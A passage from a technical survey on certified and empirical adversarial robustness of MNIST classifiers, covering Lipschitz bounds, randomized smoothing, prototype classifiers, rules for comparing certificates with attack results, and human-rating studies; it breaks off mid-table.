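A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it stretches distances. If an attacker changes the image by a length of ε, the vector of ten scores moves by at most Lε. The worst case is that the correct digit's score falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. Each score then moves by Lε/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2·Lε. The label is therefore safe up to

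**radius = (F_y(x) − F_c(x)) / (√2 · L)**

where F_y is the correct digit's score and F_c the runner-up's. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these methods, stress how cheap this is. Once L is known, a certificate takes a single pass through the network.

It is difficult to find a small enough L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, but it is usually far too large, because the calculation assumes that every layer stretches most in exactly the direction the previous layer did. On an MNIST network, Fazlyab and colleagues found that the product of the layers' constants made √2·L about 2,760, and a tighter calculation reduced it to 420. They then bounded the lead between each pair of digits directly, which replaces √2·L with a separate constant for each pair, and these constants averaged 64.

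At radius 1.58, a constant of 64 requires a lead of about 101, while a constant of 2,760 requires a lead of 4,360. Fazlyab and colleagues certified barely 1% of the test images at that radius with the layer-by-layer method, and 63.4% with the tighter pairwise constants on the same kind of network.

Several MNIST results rest on a version of this bound:

- GloRo uses one constant for the whole input space. During training, the network has an extra output that wins whenever the lead is too small to certify.
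- LocLip calculates a constant that holds only near each image, which is smaller.
- BCP also tracks the range of values that each layer can produce.
- Orthogonal convolutions preserve lengths, so every layer has a constant of 1 and so does the whole network. A lead of 2.23 is then enough at radius 1.58.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier because it uses only the labels that the classifier returns. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common label. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on a 784-pixel image has a length of 14, about nine times the attacker's limit of 1.5.

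Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The majority label cannot change within

**radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

as Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, state the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, researchers count every other label as the runner-up, so that p_B is 1 − p_A. This gives the simpler formula

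**radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)**

The simpler formula never gives a larger radius than the full one. If p_A is 0.90, p_B is 0.05 and σ is 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.73 and the simpler one gives 0.64.

The formula can be derived by assuming that the underlying classifier has a flat decision boundary at distance R from the image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it, and this part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The share of copies that stay on the correct side is therefore Φ(R/σ), and solving p_A = Φ(R/σ) for R gives the formula. Cohen and colleagues proved that the flat boundary is the worst case, so any other classifier with the same p_A is safe up to at least the same radius.

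Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the radius depends on a sample. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit for p_A with an error rate of 0.1%, so each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate. Over the 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten, which would raise the certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

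The sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) found that, for models that label every pixel of an image, a Lipschitz certificate was about 600 times faster to compute than a comparable one from smoothing.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on how the underlying network is trained. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies 67.3% of MNIST images at radius 1.5 when the network is trained only on noisy images. Training on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier, a method from Salman and colleagues, raises this to 81.1% in tests by Jeong and colleagues. SmoothMix reaches 81.8% by blending each training image with a distant adversarial example and training the network to be less confident the further the blend is from the original. All three use the same formula and sample size, so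 the gains of up to 14.5 points come entirely from better underlying networks.

### Exact radii for prototype classifiers

A nearest prototype classifier needs neither a relaxation nor a sample, because quadratic programs give its exact radius. For each prototype w_j of a wrong digit, one finds the closest image x′ that is at least as near to w_j as to every prototype w_i of the correct digit:

**r_j = min ‖x′ − x‖, subject to ‖x′ − w_j‖ ≤ ‖x′ − w_i‖ for all i, with pixels between 0 and 1**

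The smallest r_j is the true radius.

Voráček and Hein trained their prototypes to maximise the average hyperplane bound over the training images. They capped the bound for each image because training could otherwise raise the average by giving a few images enormous radii at the expense of the rest. Misclassified images count as negative distances, so they also affect where the prototypes move. Training takes a few hours on a laptop.

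The nearest-neighbour classifier has an exact robust accuracy of 52.1% at radius 1.5. Learning the prototypes raises this to 75.5%, with only 400 prototypes per digit. At radius 1.58, a quick lower bound certifies 67% of the test images in under two seconds, and the full calculation certifies 73.0%.

### The results as of 2022

Voráček and Hein collected the following MNIST results. A dash means that they list no figure.

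| Classifier | Unaltered images | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 1.58 | Under attack at 1.58 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 88.1% | – | 44.5% | 67.9% | – |
| BCP | 92.4% | – | 47.9% | 64.7% | – |
| LocLip | 96.3% | – | 55.8% | 78.2% | – |
| Orthogonal convolutions | 98.1% | – | 61.0% | 75.5% | – |
| GloRo | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | 81.9% | – |
| Nearest neighbour (exact) | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
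| Saralajew and colleagues' prototypes (exact) | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes (exact) | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| SmoothMix, σ = 0.5 | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | – | 0% |
| SmoothMix, σ = 1 | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | – | 44.9% |

At radius 1.58, Voráček and Hein's classifier has a certified accuracy of 73.0%, at least 10 points higher than any of the neural networks with a deterministic certificate. It isn't necessarily more robust than all of them, because GloRo's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 62.8% and 81.9%. For the five neural networks, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by 14.5 points (orthogonal convolutions) to 23.4 points (CAP).

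Voráček and Hein tested the orthogonal convolutions with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks used for the other four figures. They warn that this network's lower figure of 75.5% therefore doesn't show that it is less robust.

They also produced the 61.0% themselves, because the designers of that network had published no MNIST result. They tried 20 settings, checked the certified accuracy of each after every pass through the training data, and kept the highest value, which slightly favours the network. These values ranged from 57.2% to 61.0%. But they had to pad the images with black pixels to fit a design meant for larger images, and they think this was probably not the best way to adapt it.

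The last row combines figures from two SmoothMix models. In Jeong and colleagues' results, the model with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images has a certified accuracy of 44.8% at radius 2.0, while the model with 44.9% certified accuracy has 93.3% accuracy on unaltered images. These differences hardly matter. The figures for GloRo differ more between papers. Fazlyab and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 50.1% at radius 1.58, with 68.9% under attack and 92.9% on unaltered images. All three numbers are lower than Voráček and Hein's, so the two sets of figures evidently come from different versions of the network.

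### Why smoothing falls to zero

SmoothMix with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 70.0% at radius 1.75 and 0% at radius 2.0. This drop comes from the number of noisy copies, not from attacks.

Suppose all n copies of an image get the same label. The true probability p_A could still be slightly below 1, because n copies agree with probability p_A to the power n. With an error rate of 0.1%, the lower confidence limit is the value at which this probability equals 0.001. The largest radius that the procedure can ever certify is therefore

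**maximum radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))**

For n = 100,000, the confidence limit is 0.99993 and the maximum certified radius is 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1. The published results are consistent with these limits. The table gives Jeong and colleagues' certified accuracies for one version of SmoothMix at three noise levels.

| l2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
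|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 88.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.7% | 95.3% | 83.5% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 92.7% | 77.9% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 70.0% | 53.8% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 44.8% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 28.9% |

Every 0% entry is at a radius beyond the maximum for its column. It means that the procedure could prove nothing at that radius, whatever the classifier's true accuracy.

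More copies would raise the limit only slowly. Certifying an image at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5 would require about 218,000 copies that all get the same label. A million copies would raise the maximum from 1.91 to only 2.17.

Stronger noise raises the limit much faster, but makes the digits harder to recognise because it hides more of them. At radius 1.5, an image passes with σ = 0.5 only if at most about 100 of its 100,000 copies get a different label. With σ = 1, about 6,400 may do so. Even so, fewer images pass with the stronger noise, and SmoothMix's certified accuracy at this radius falls by 19 points.

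### What has improved since 2022?

Among Lipschitz methods, Fazlyab and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at radius 1.58 to 63.4%, with 96.3% on unaltered images. They trained their network to increase the certified radius directly, using the pairwise constants described above. They report a 7.5-point gain over the previous state of the art, by which they mean LocLip. Their network is only 0.6 points ahead of the better version of GloRo and almost 10 points behind Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier. It kept 88.0% accuracy under PGD, so its true robust accuracy could be well above the prototype classifier's, though nobody has proved this.

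Smoothing has improved more, especially at larger radii. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, combined it with a Lipschitz bound. They split a network in two and add the noise between the halves instead of to the image. The second half then has a smoothing radius R, measured at the point where the noise enters. If the first half stretches distances near the image by at most a factor L, an image change of length ε reaches that point with a length of at most Lε. The whole network is therefore safe up to

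**radius = R / L**

as long as L is valid for all changes up to that length. Zhong and Tandon train the first half to keep L small, typically below 1. If R is 1.2 and L is 0.6, for example, the certificate extends to 2.0. The ceiling for smoothing still applies to R, but dividing by a small L moves it outwards.

Their comparison includes DRT, which trains several networks to work together and smooths their combined prediction, and Consistency, which trains a network to give similar outputs for different noisy copies of an image.

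| Method | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 1.75 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained only with noise | 67.3% | 46.2% | 32.5% |
| SmoothMix | 81.8% | 70.7% | 44.9% |
| Consistency | 82.2% | 70.5% | 45.5% |
| DRT | 83.3% | 69.6% | 48.3% |
| SPLITZ | 80.2% | 71.3% | 62.3% |

A row in this table may combine figures from different classifiers. Jeong and colleagues' three SmoothMix figures come from three different models, two with σ = 0.5 and one with σ = 1. Using only one of these models for all three radii would mean a lower certified accuracy at one or more of them. Voráček and Hein's 75.5%, 73.0% and 56.1% all come from one classifier.

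Small differences in the table may also reflect tuning more than method. Zhong and Tandon took the figures for earlier methods from the papers that introduced them or from later benchmarks. When Jeong and colleagues trained networks with Consistency themselves, they measured 78.5% at radius 1.5 and 60.5% at 1.75, which are 4 and 10 points below the table's figures. The gap of 1 to 3 points between the best methods at radius 1.5 is smaller than both of these differences, while SPLITZ's 14-point lead at radius 2.0 is larger.

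The highest certified accuracies are now as follows.

| l2 radius | With high probability | With certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 83.3% (DRT) | 75.5% (Voráček and Hein) |
| 1.58 | about 78% (SmoothMix, interpolated) | 73.0% (Voráček and Hein) |
| 1.75 | 71.3% (SPLITZ) | 56.1% to 73.0% (Voráček and Hein, limits from 1.58 and 2.0) |
| 2.0 | 62.3% (SPLITZ) | 56.1% (Voráček and Hein) |

Papers on smoothing don't usually report results at a radius of 1.58, so the value in that row is an estimate. Linear interpolation between a single SmoothMix model's 81.8% at 1.5 and 70.0% at 1.75 gives 78%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because this model's certified accuracy falls faster as the radius grows. DRT may do better still.

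In 2022, Voráček and Hein reported that their prototype classifier outperformed smoothing at large radii. SPLITZ has since overtaken it by about 6 points at radius 2.0. Among methods whose certificates hold with certainty, Khan and colleagues still cited the prototype classifier in November 2026 as the best on MNIST for l2 changes.

Some recent work on MNIST certificates concerns whether the program that computes them can be trusted. The formulas above assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds almost every result, and the program may contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program for Lipschitz certificates and a proof that the program is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding and reports a certified accuracy of about 95% on MNIST, but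 at a radius of 0.3, where Voráček and Hein's prototypes already had an exact robust accuracy of 95.6%.

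## When can an attack result be compared with a certificate?

Attacks showed that the accuracy of ABS at an l2 radius of 1.5 is at most 80%. At the same radius, SmoothMix, a version of randomized smoothing, has a certified accuracy of 81.8%, and the best nearest prototype classifier has an exact robust accuracy of 75.5%. One can't simply rank the three figures by size, because they are respectively an upper limit, a lower limit and a true value.

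### The comparison rule

Suppose classifier A has only an attack result and classifier B has a certificate, at the same radius and on the same test images. A's true robust accuracy is at most its empirical robust accuracy, and B's is at least its certified accuracy. If B's certified accuracy is at least as high as A's empirical robust accuracy, then

**true(A) ≤ empirical(A) ≤ certified(B) ≤ true(B)**

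and B is at least as robust as A. Later research can only strengthen this conclusion, because a better attack lowers A's figure and a better proof raises B's.

If A's empirical accuracy is higher than B's certified accuracy, the comparison doesn't establish whether A or B is more robust. Two invented cases show the difference. In both, attacks leave A with 80% accuracy, and B labels 97% of unaltered images correctly.

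| B's certified accuracy | A's true robust accuracy | B's true robust accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% to 80% | 85% to 97% | B is more robust |
| 70% | 0% to 80% | 70% to 97% | undecided |

In the undecided case, A might be at 78% and B at 72%, or A at 60% and B at 90%.

Two attack results can never prove that one model is more robust than another, however far apart they are. At radius 1.5, attacks left ABS with 80% accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' network with 35%. Proving that ABS is more robust would require certifying at least 35% of the test images for ABS. The radii that Schott and colleagues estimated might come close, since their mean of 0.690 allows up to 46% of images to reach 1.5. That is still too few to show that ABS is more robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose exact figure is 52.1%.

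### ABS at radius 1.5

Under the rule, SmoothMix is more robust than ABS at radius 1.5 by at least 1.8 points. But both figures involve chance, and the lead is small.

The larger uncertainty comes from the unknown number of images that Schott and colleagues attacked. For an accuracy p measured on n random images, the 95% margin of error is

**1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )**

With p = 0.80 and n = 1,000, the 95% margin of error is 2.5 points either way, so the same attacks on the full test set might have left ABS with 82.5% accuracy. The 1.8-point lead would exceed the margin only if the attacks covered about 1,900 images or more. If they covered all 10,000, both figures are for the same images and there is no sampling error.

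The smoothing certificate is also probabilistic, with at most ten false certificates expected among the 10,000 test images. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than 21 false certificates is below 0.1%. Removing 21 images from the certified count would lower the certified accuracy by only 0.2 points.

At radius 1.5, DRT has the highest published certified accuracy of any smoothing method, 83.3%. This is 3.3 points above ABS, which would exceed the margin for 1,000 images. However, published figures for another smoothing method, Consistency, differ by almost 4 points between papers. Smoothing is probably more robust than ABS at this radius, but the published figures are not consistent enough to confirm it.

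It is not known whether ABS or the prototype classifier is more robust. Voráček and Hein computed the prototype classifier's 75.5% exactly, so all the uncertainty is about ABS. ABS is more robust only if its true robust accuracy is less than 4.5 points below the accuracy measured under attack. The earlier rough estimate of its accuracy under a better attack was about 75%, almost the same as the prototype classifier's.

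### Smaller and larger radii

Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, compared certificates with the attack results for ABS at four radii. Their method is a form of randomized smoothing that removes noise from each copy of the image before classifying it. For a noisy copy y, the estimate of the clean image is

**x̂(y) = y − σ²∇φ(y)**

where φ is a learned function that is low where noisy digits are common and high where they are rare. The step therefore moves each copy towards more plausible images. Saremi and Srivastava also trained the classifier on adversarial examples and used a million noisy copies per image for the certificates.

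In their tests with a linear classifier that labels 92% of unaltered digits correctly, ordinary smoothing certified 7% of the test images at radius 1.5. Adding denoising alone raised this to 56%.

The ABS values in their comparison evidently come from the accuracy curve that Schott and colleagues plotted, so they could be off by about a percentage point. They are more precise than the limits derived earlier from the few accuracies printed in that paper. The table combines them with the certified figures from the previous section. The ABS value at 1.58 is interpolated.

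| l2 radius | ABS, at most | Smoothing, at least | Prototype classifier, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 98% (Saremi and Srivastava) | 75.5% to 95.6% |
| 1.0 | 85% | 95% (Saremi and Srivastava) | 75.5% to 95.6% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 81.8% (SmoothMix) | 75.5% |
| 1.58 | about 78% | about 78% (SmoothMix, interpolated) | 73.0% |
| 2.0 | 67% | 62.3% (SPLITZ) | 56.1% |

At radii 0.5 and 1.0, smoothing is clearly more robust than ABS. Its leads of 6 and 10 points would exceed the margin of error even if Schott and colleagues had attacked only 100 images. The two smoothing figures may come from different classifiers, but a single SmoothMix model is also well above ABS at both radii, with certified accuracies of 97.0% and 92.7%.

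At 1.58, the two figures are too close to distinguish. At 2.0, ABS's figure is higher than both others, so no conclusion follows from the rule. Saremi and Srivastava's own classifier has a certified accuracy of 57% at 2.0, which is also below ABS's figure.

A stronger attack on ABS could still prove that SPLITZ is more robust at 2.0. If the attack found changes 8% shorter than the known ones, as the earlier estimate assumed, ABS's accuracy under attack would fall to about 57%, below SPLITZ's certified accuracy. Proving that ABS is more robust would require a certificate for ABS and a successful attack on SPLITZ.

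The prototype classifier's order relative to ABS is open at every radius in the table.

### Matching norm, radius and pixel scale

The rule applies only if both figures refer to the same set of permitted changes. An l2 certificate can be converted into an l-infinity certificate, but the certified radius becomes much smaller. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* explains that certifying an l-infinity radius ε this way requires an l2 radius of ε√d, where d is the number of input values.

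For MNIST, √d is 28, so an l-infinity radius of 0.1 requires an l2 radius of 2.8. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) lists a best such result for smoothing on MNIST at 0.1 of about 12% certified accuracy, which is close to the 11% that answering "1" for every image would reach.

Converting an l-infinity certificate to an l2 certificate weakens the guarantee just as much. A change of l2 length ε can alter a single pixel by up to ε, so a certificate for l-infinity radius 0.3 guarantees only an l2 radius of 0.3, unless the proof uses more information about the classifier.

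Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, compare certified l2 accuracy with empirical l-infinity accuracy. They say HyCAS, an image classifier with random noise inside the network, narrows the gap between the two. But because the two figures bound accuracy under different kinds of perturbation, the gap doesn't measure how loose the proof is or how weak the attacks are.

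An l2 certificate can be compared with an l-infinity attack result for the same classifier once the certificate is converted to the attack's budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, a common l-infinity budget is 8/255. An l2 radius of 1.74 is needed to cover every change within that budget. One version of HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 23.4% at l2 radius 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so the conversion gives it a certified accuracy between 12.5% and 23.4% for the l-infinity budget.

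The same problem arises within a single set of attack results. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) test a defence for large photographs with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for some attacks and an l2 budget of 1 for others. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the l-infinity budget allows a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 6.1, so a certificate at l2 radius 1 would be comparable only with the l2 attack results.

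Researchers also scale pixels differently. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) rescales every MNIST image to an l2 length of 1. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9 when pixels run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1.5 on that scale becomes about 0.16 after rescaling. For a comparison with another method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen and colleagues prepared their images as that method did, and they warn that the resulting radii don't match those elsewhere in the paper.

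### Matching images and denominators

Measuring accuracy on a sample of test images adds sampling error, which may affect the ABS results too. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* bases its MNIST curves on 100 images in one case and 500 in another. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 500. Testing both classifiers on the same sample helps, because neither can benefit from easier images.

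The denominator matters too. Jung and Szyller define robust accuracy as a share of the whole test set, but attack success rate as a share of the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The conversion is

**robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)**

where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. In their tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 84.22% and an attack success rate of 41.31%, which gives a robust accuracy of 49.43%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 58.69%, which is 9 points too high.

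The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. CROWN-IBP, a certified defence in the same tests, had a much lower attack success rate than the other network (14.80% against 41.31%), but its robust accuracy was also far lower, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which was 35.94% for CROWN-IBP.

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026), the attacker tries to disguise malicious network traffic that the detector has correctly flagged. An attack success rate for this attacker leaves out harmless traffic and any malicious traffic that the detector had already missed, so 100% minus that rate isn't comparable with a certified accuracy for all traffic.

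The figures for ABS, SmoothMix and the prototype classifier all use the whole test set and count images misclassified without an attack as failures. The rule therefore holds even though their clean accuracies differ (99.0%, 98.7% and 97.3%). Clean accuracy still matters when choosing between them, because a classifier may gain robustness at large radii but make more errors on ordinary images. For instance, SmoothMix with σ = 1 has a certified accuracy of about 45% at radius 2.0, but a clean accuracy of only about 94%.

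### Abstentions

A smoothed classifier abstains when the vote among noisy copies of the input is too close, whereas ABS always gives a label. Leaving abstentions out of the denominator can make the smoothed classifier's accuracy look much higher. In Li's tests, standard smoothing abstained on up to 68% of inputs because it added noise to features that the attacker could not control. Suppose a classifier abstains on 68 of 100 inputs and has certified, correct labels for 30 of the other 32. Its certified accuracy is 94% on the inputs it labels but 30% on all inputs, and only the 30% is comparable with the 80% for ABS.

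Abstentions also complicate attacks on a smoothed classifier. The certificate guarantees that the correct label keeps its majority among all possible noisy copies, but a program can classify only a sample of them. Saremi and Srivastava mention a suggestion to use about 100 copies for everyday predictions instead of the 100,000 used for certification, which would lead to more abstentions.

For example, suppose an image has a certified radius of 1.6 with σ = 0.5, and an attacker changes it by 1.5. In the worst case, 58% of noisy copies still get the correct label. With 100,000 copies, the majority is clear. With 100 copies and an error rate of 0.1%, the program needs at least 67 votes for one label, so it will usually abstain. The certificate is correct, but a test that counts abstentions as errors would record a successful attack.

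### Matching the deployed classifier

SmoothMix's 81.8% applies to the vote among noisy copies. It does not guarantee anything about the underlying network run once without noise, and an attack on that network does not give an upper limit on the vote's robust accuracy.

A classifier and its smoothed version can disagree even on an unaltered input. Saremi and Srivastava prove this for a simple case with normally distributed data and a linear classifier h. Smoothing with denoising gives the label h(βx), where β is between 0 and 1 and depends on the noise. If β is 0.5 and h separates numbers above 1 from those below it, then h puts the input 1.5 in the upper group. The smoothed classifier evaluates h at 0.75 and puts the same input in the lower group, which is the label the certificate applies to.

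HyCAS has a similar restriction. Dhar and colleagues derive its certified radius from scores averaged over the network's internal noise, so a single noisy run can still give a different label.

If a defence processes the image before classifying it, the attack result and the certificate must both include that step. Guesmi and Shafique's defence passes the image through small learned filters before an existing classifier labels it. With a ResNet-v2 network, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.30% when the attacker knew the network but not the filters. This is a valid upper limit on the defended classifier's robust accuracy, but possibly a loose one. A certificate for the network without the filters would not be comparable with it.

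Guesmi and Shafique also prove an upper bound on how often a change designed for one of their filters succeeds against another. The bound contains an unspecified constant and doesn't cover changes designed for all the filters together, so one can't calculate a certified accuracy from it.

### What would refute each figure?

A single error inside a certified radius disproves a certificate, while an attack result already allows for failures. Smoothing is a partial exception because its guarantee allows a small share of certificates to be false. One counterexample would still disprove the certificate for that image, but only more false certificates than the guarantee allows would show that the method or the program is wrong.

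Schott and colleagues could test the estimated radii for ABS in the same way, by comparing each image's estimated radius with the length of the shortest successful attack on it. An attack that changed an image's label within its estimated radius would show that one of the searches had failed.

Jung and Szyller designed an audit that looks for a classifier's weakest points. They create "canaries" by selecting training images that a reference model places near a boundary between two labels and giving each one the wrong label from the other side. After training, the auditor keeps the canaries that the classifier has learned with the wrong label and searches for a small change to each that restores the original label.

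The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images (500) as canaries. The table gives results for three forms of adversarial training at l-infinity 8/255. MART puts more weight on misclassified images, and TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries with the wrong label learned | Learned canaries restored |
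|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three methods have almost the same robust accuracy but very different results on the canaries. With Mądry and colleagues' method, half the budget was enough to restore 61.13% of the learned canaries.

These results don't refute the robust accuracies. Jung and Szyller deliberately chose difficult canaries, and they say their audit doesn't support conclusions about an average image. Restoring a canary also moves an image back to its correct label, whereas an ordinary attack causes an error. But selection doesn't explain the whole difference. When they chose both the images and the wrong labels at random for TRADES, the attack still restored 52.27% of the 88 canaries the classifier had learned, compared with a success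 rate of 38.78% on ordinary images. With only 88 canaries, the margin of error is about 10 points.

The audit can refute a certified defence by finding an attack that succeeds within the certified radius, but it found none. The mean certified radius was much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images, at 0.061 versus 0.449 for randomized smoothing (l2) and 0.0090 versus 0.0459 for CROWN-IBP (l-infinity). The attack restored 26.92% of the learned canaries for smoothing and 31.71% for CROWN-IBP, but always with changes larger than the certified radius.

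This is limited evidence that the certificates are correct, because the classifiers had learned only 234 and 164 canaries. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a certified radius of zero, so they could not reveal a false certificate.

### What should a paper report?

A paper should report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for each classifier, at a series of radii. The figures that Voráček and Hein collected at radius 1.58 show why both are useful. Their prototype classifier has an exact robust accuracy of 73.0%. Attacks reduced the accuracy of two of the certified networks, CAP and BCP, to 67.9% and 64.7%, so the prototype classifier is more robust than either. The networks' certified accuracies of 44.5% and 47.9% alone could not have shown this, because their true robust accuracies might have been much higher. The other three networks kept between 75.5% and 81.9% accuracy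 under attack, so they could be more or less robust than the prototype classifier.

Comparing results at a single radius can also mislead. SmoothMix with σ = 0.5 has a higher certified accuracy at 1.5 than ABS has under attack, but its certified accuracy at 2.0 is zero, because 100,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius that large. A reader who saw only the figures at 2.0 might conclude that ABS was far more robust. Papers on smoothing should therefore report the number of copies, the largest radius they can certify, and an upper limit on robust accuracy found by attacking the vote. For SmoothMix at 1.5, the only upper limit in Voráček and Hein's comparison is its clean accuracy of 98.7%.

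Schott and colleagues published a full curve of ABS's accuracy under attack but only the mean of its estimated radii. They had to estimate a radius for every test image to calculate that mean, so they could have plotted the share of images above each radius without further computation.

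## What do l2 numbers leave out?

Accuracy at an l2 radius doesn't show what the successful attacks look like, or whether the original label still fits the altered image. Schott and colleagues would consider MNIST solved only when a model reached 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could be either of two digits.

### Do the adversarial examples of ABS look like two digits?

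Schott and colleagues picked a random test image of each digit and showed the smallest l2 change that any attack had found for each classifier. For the plain network, the changes are almost invisible. For Mądry and colleagues' network, they are easy to see but make little sense to a person. For ABS, many of the altered images look like something between two digits. Appendix figures show random examples of small, medium and large changes, which guards against choosing only flattering ones.

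The evidence is purely visual, because Schott and colleagues did not ask people to label the images or count how many looked ambiguous. The figures also show only the changes that the attacks found, so they would omit a smaller, meaningless-looking change that every attack missed. Latent Descent moves an image towards a rival digit's reconstruction, so its results tend to look like a blend of two digits whatever the model's weaknesses are.

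Schott and colleagues also claim that ABS gives no confident label to noise. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until a classifier was at least 90% sure that it showed a 1. The plain network and Mądry and colleagues' network both reached this confidence on images that nobody would recognise as a 1, but ABS did not. The offset in its softmax formula helps keep its confidence low on such images. The evidence is again a figure with a few examples and no failure rate. The search on ABS could also have failed because its gradient estimates were poor, rather than because no such image exists.

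### Ratings by 30 people

*Controversial stimuli*, whose images make two classifiers disagree, provides the human judgements that were missing. For classifiers A and B and digits a and b, the researchers maximised the score

**min( p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) )**

where p_A(a) is A's probability that the image contains the digit a. A score of 0.75 means that A gives a at least 75% and b at most 25%, while B does the reverse.

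The researchers chose 20 images for each of the 36 possible pairs of nine classifiers and added 100 ordinary test digits, for a total of 820 images. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give high ratings to several digits or to none.

ABS's probabilities had the highest average correlation with these ratings. A much simpler model, which scores an image by its pixel distances to the training images of each digit, came second. This result, like the nearest-neighbour classifier's second place under l2 attacks, suggests that part of ABS's advantage comes from comparing whole images and not from its decoders.

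The study also supports the claim about noise. Images that started as noise almost always looked like a digit by the time ABS labelled them confidently, unlike with ordinary networks. The estimated gradients were therefore good enough to steer ABS to a confident answer. The softmax offset can't explain this, because the researchers replaced the softmax with a separate probability for each digit.

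Two simpler explanations also failed. Training an ordinary network on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs as examples of non-digits didn't stop it from classifying unrecognisable images as digits. Training ten ordinary networks, one per digit as in ABS, didn't help either.

ABS still falls short of matching human perception. The average rating of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than ABS did. On the 100 ordinary test digits, every network trained directly to tell digits apart matched people better than ABS did.

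### Changes that turn one digit into another

All the attacks described so far try to change the classifier's label without changing the digit. A classifier can also make the opposite error of keeping its label after the digit has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) tested ABS for this error, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) extended the work.

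Their attack doesn't use the classifier. It takes a test image, say an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, after trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. Suppose the match is a 3. To change as few pixels as possible, the attack groups the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 into clusters and copies over only the clusters needed to make the 8 look like a 3. For l-infinity changes, it moves every pixel towards the 3 by up to the permitted amount. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand.

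Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

| Change | Images that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average) | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

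The 55% is probably too high. Tramèr and colleagues report that, of the 100 images, 55 got a new digit, 34 kept the old one and 18 led to no agreement, but these counts add up to 107. The text of the 2019 version gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The 55 may include images for which a new digit got the most votes but less than 70% of them.

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often each classifier agreed with people on the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit.

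| Change | Undefended network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
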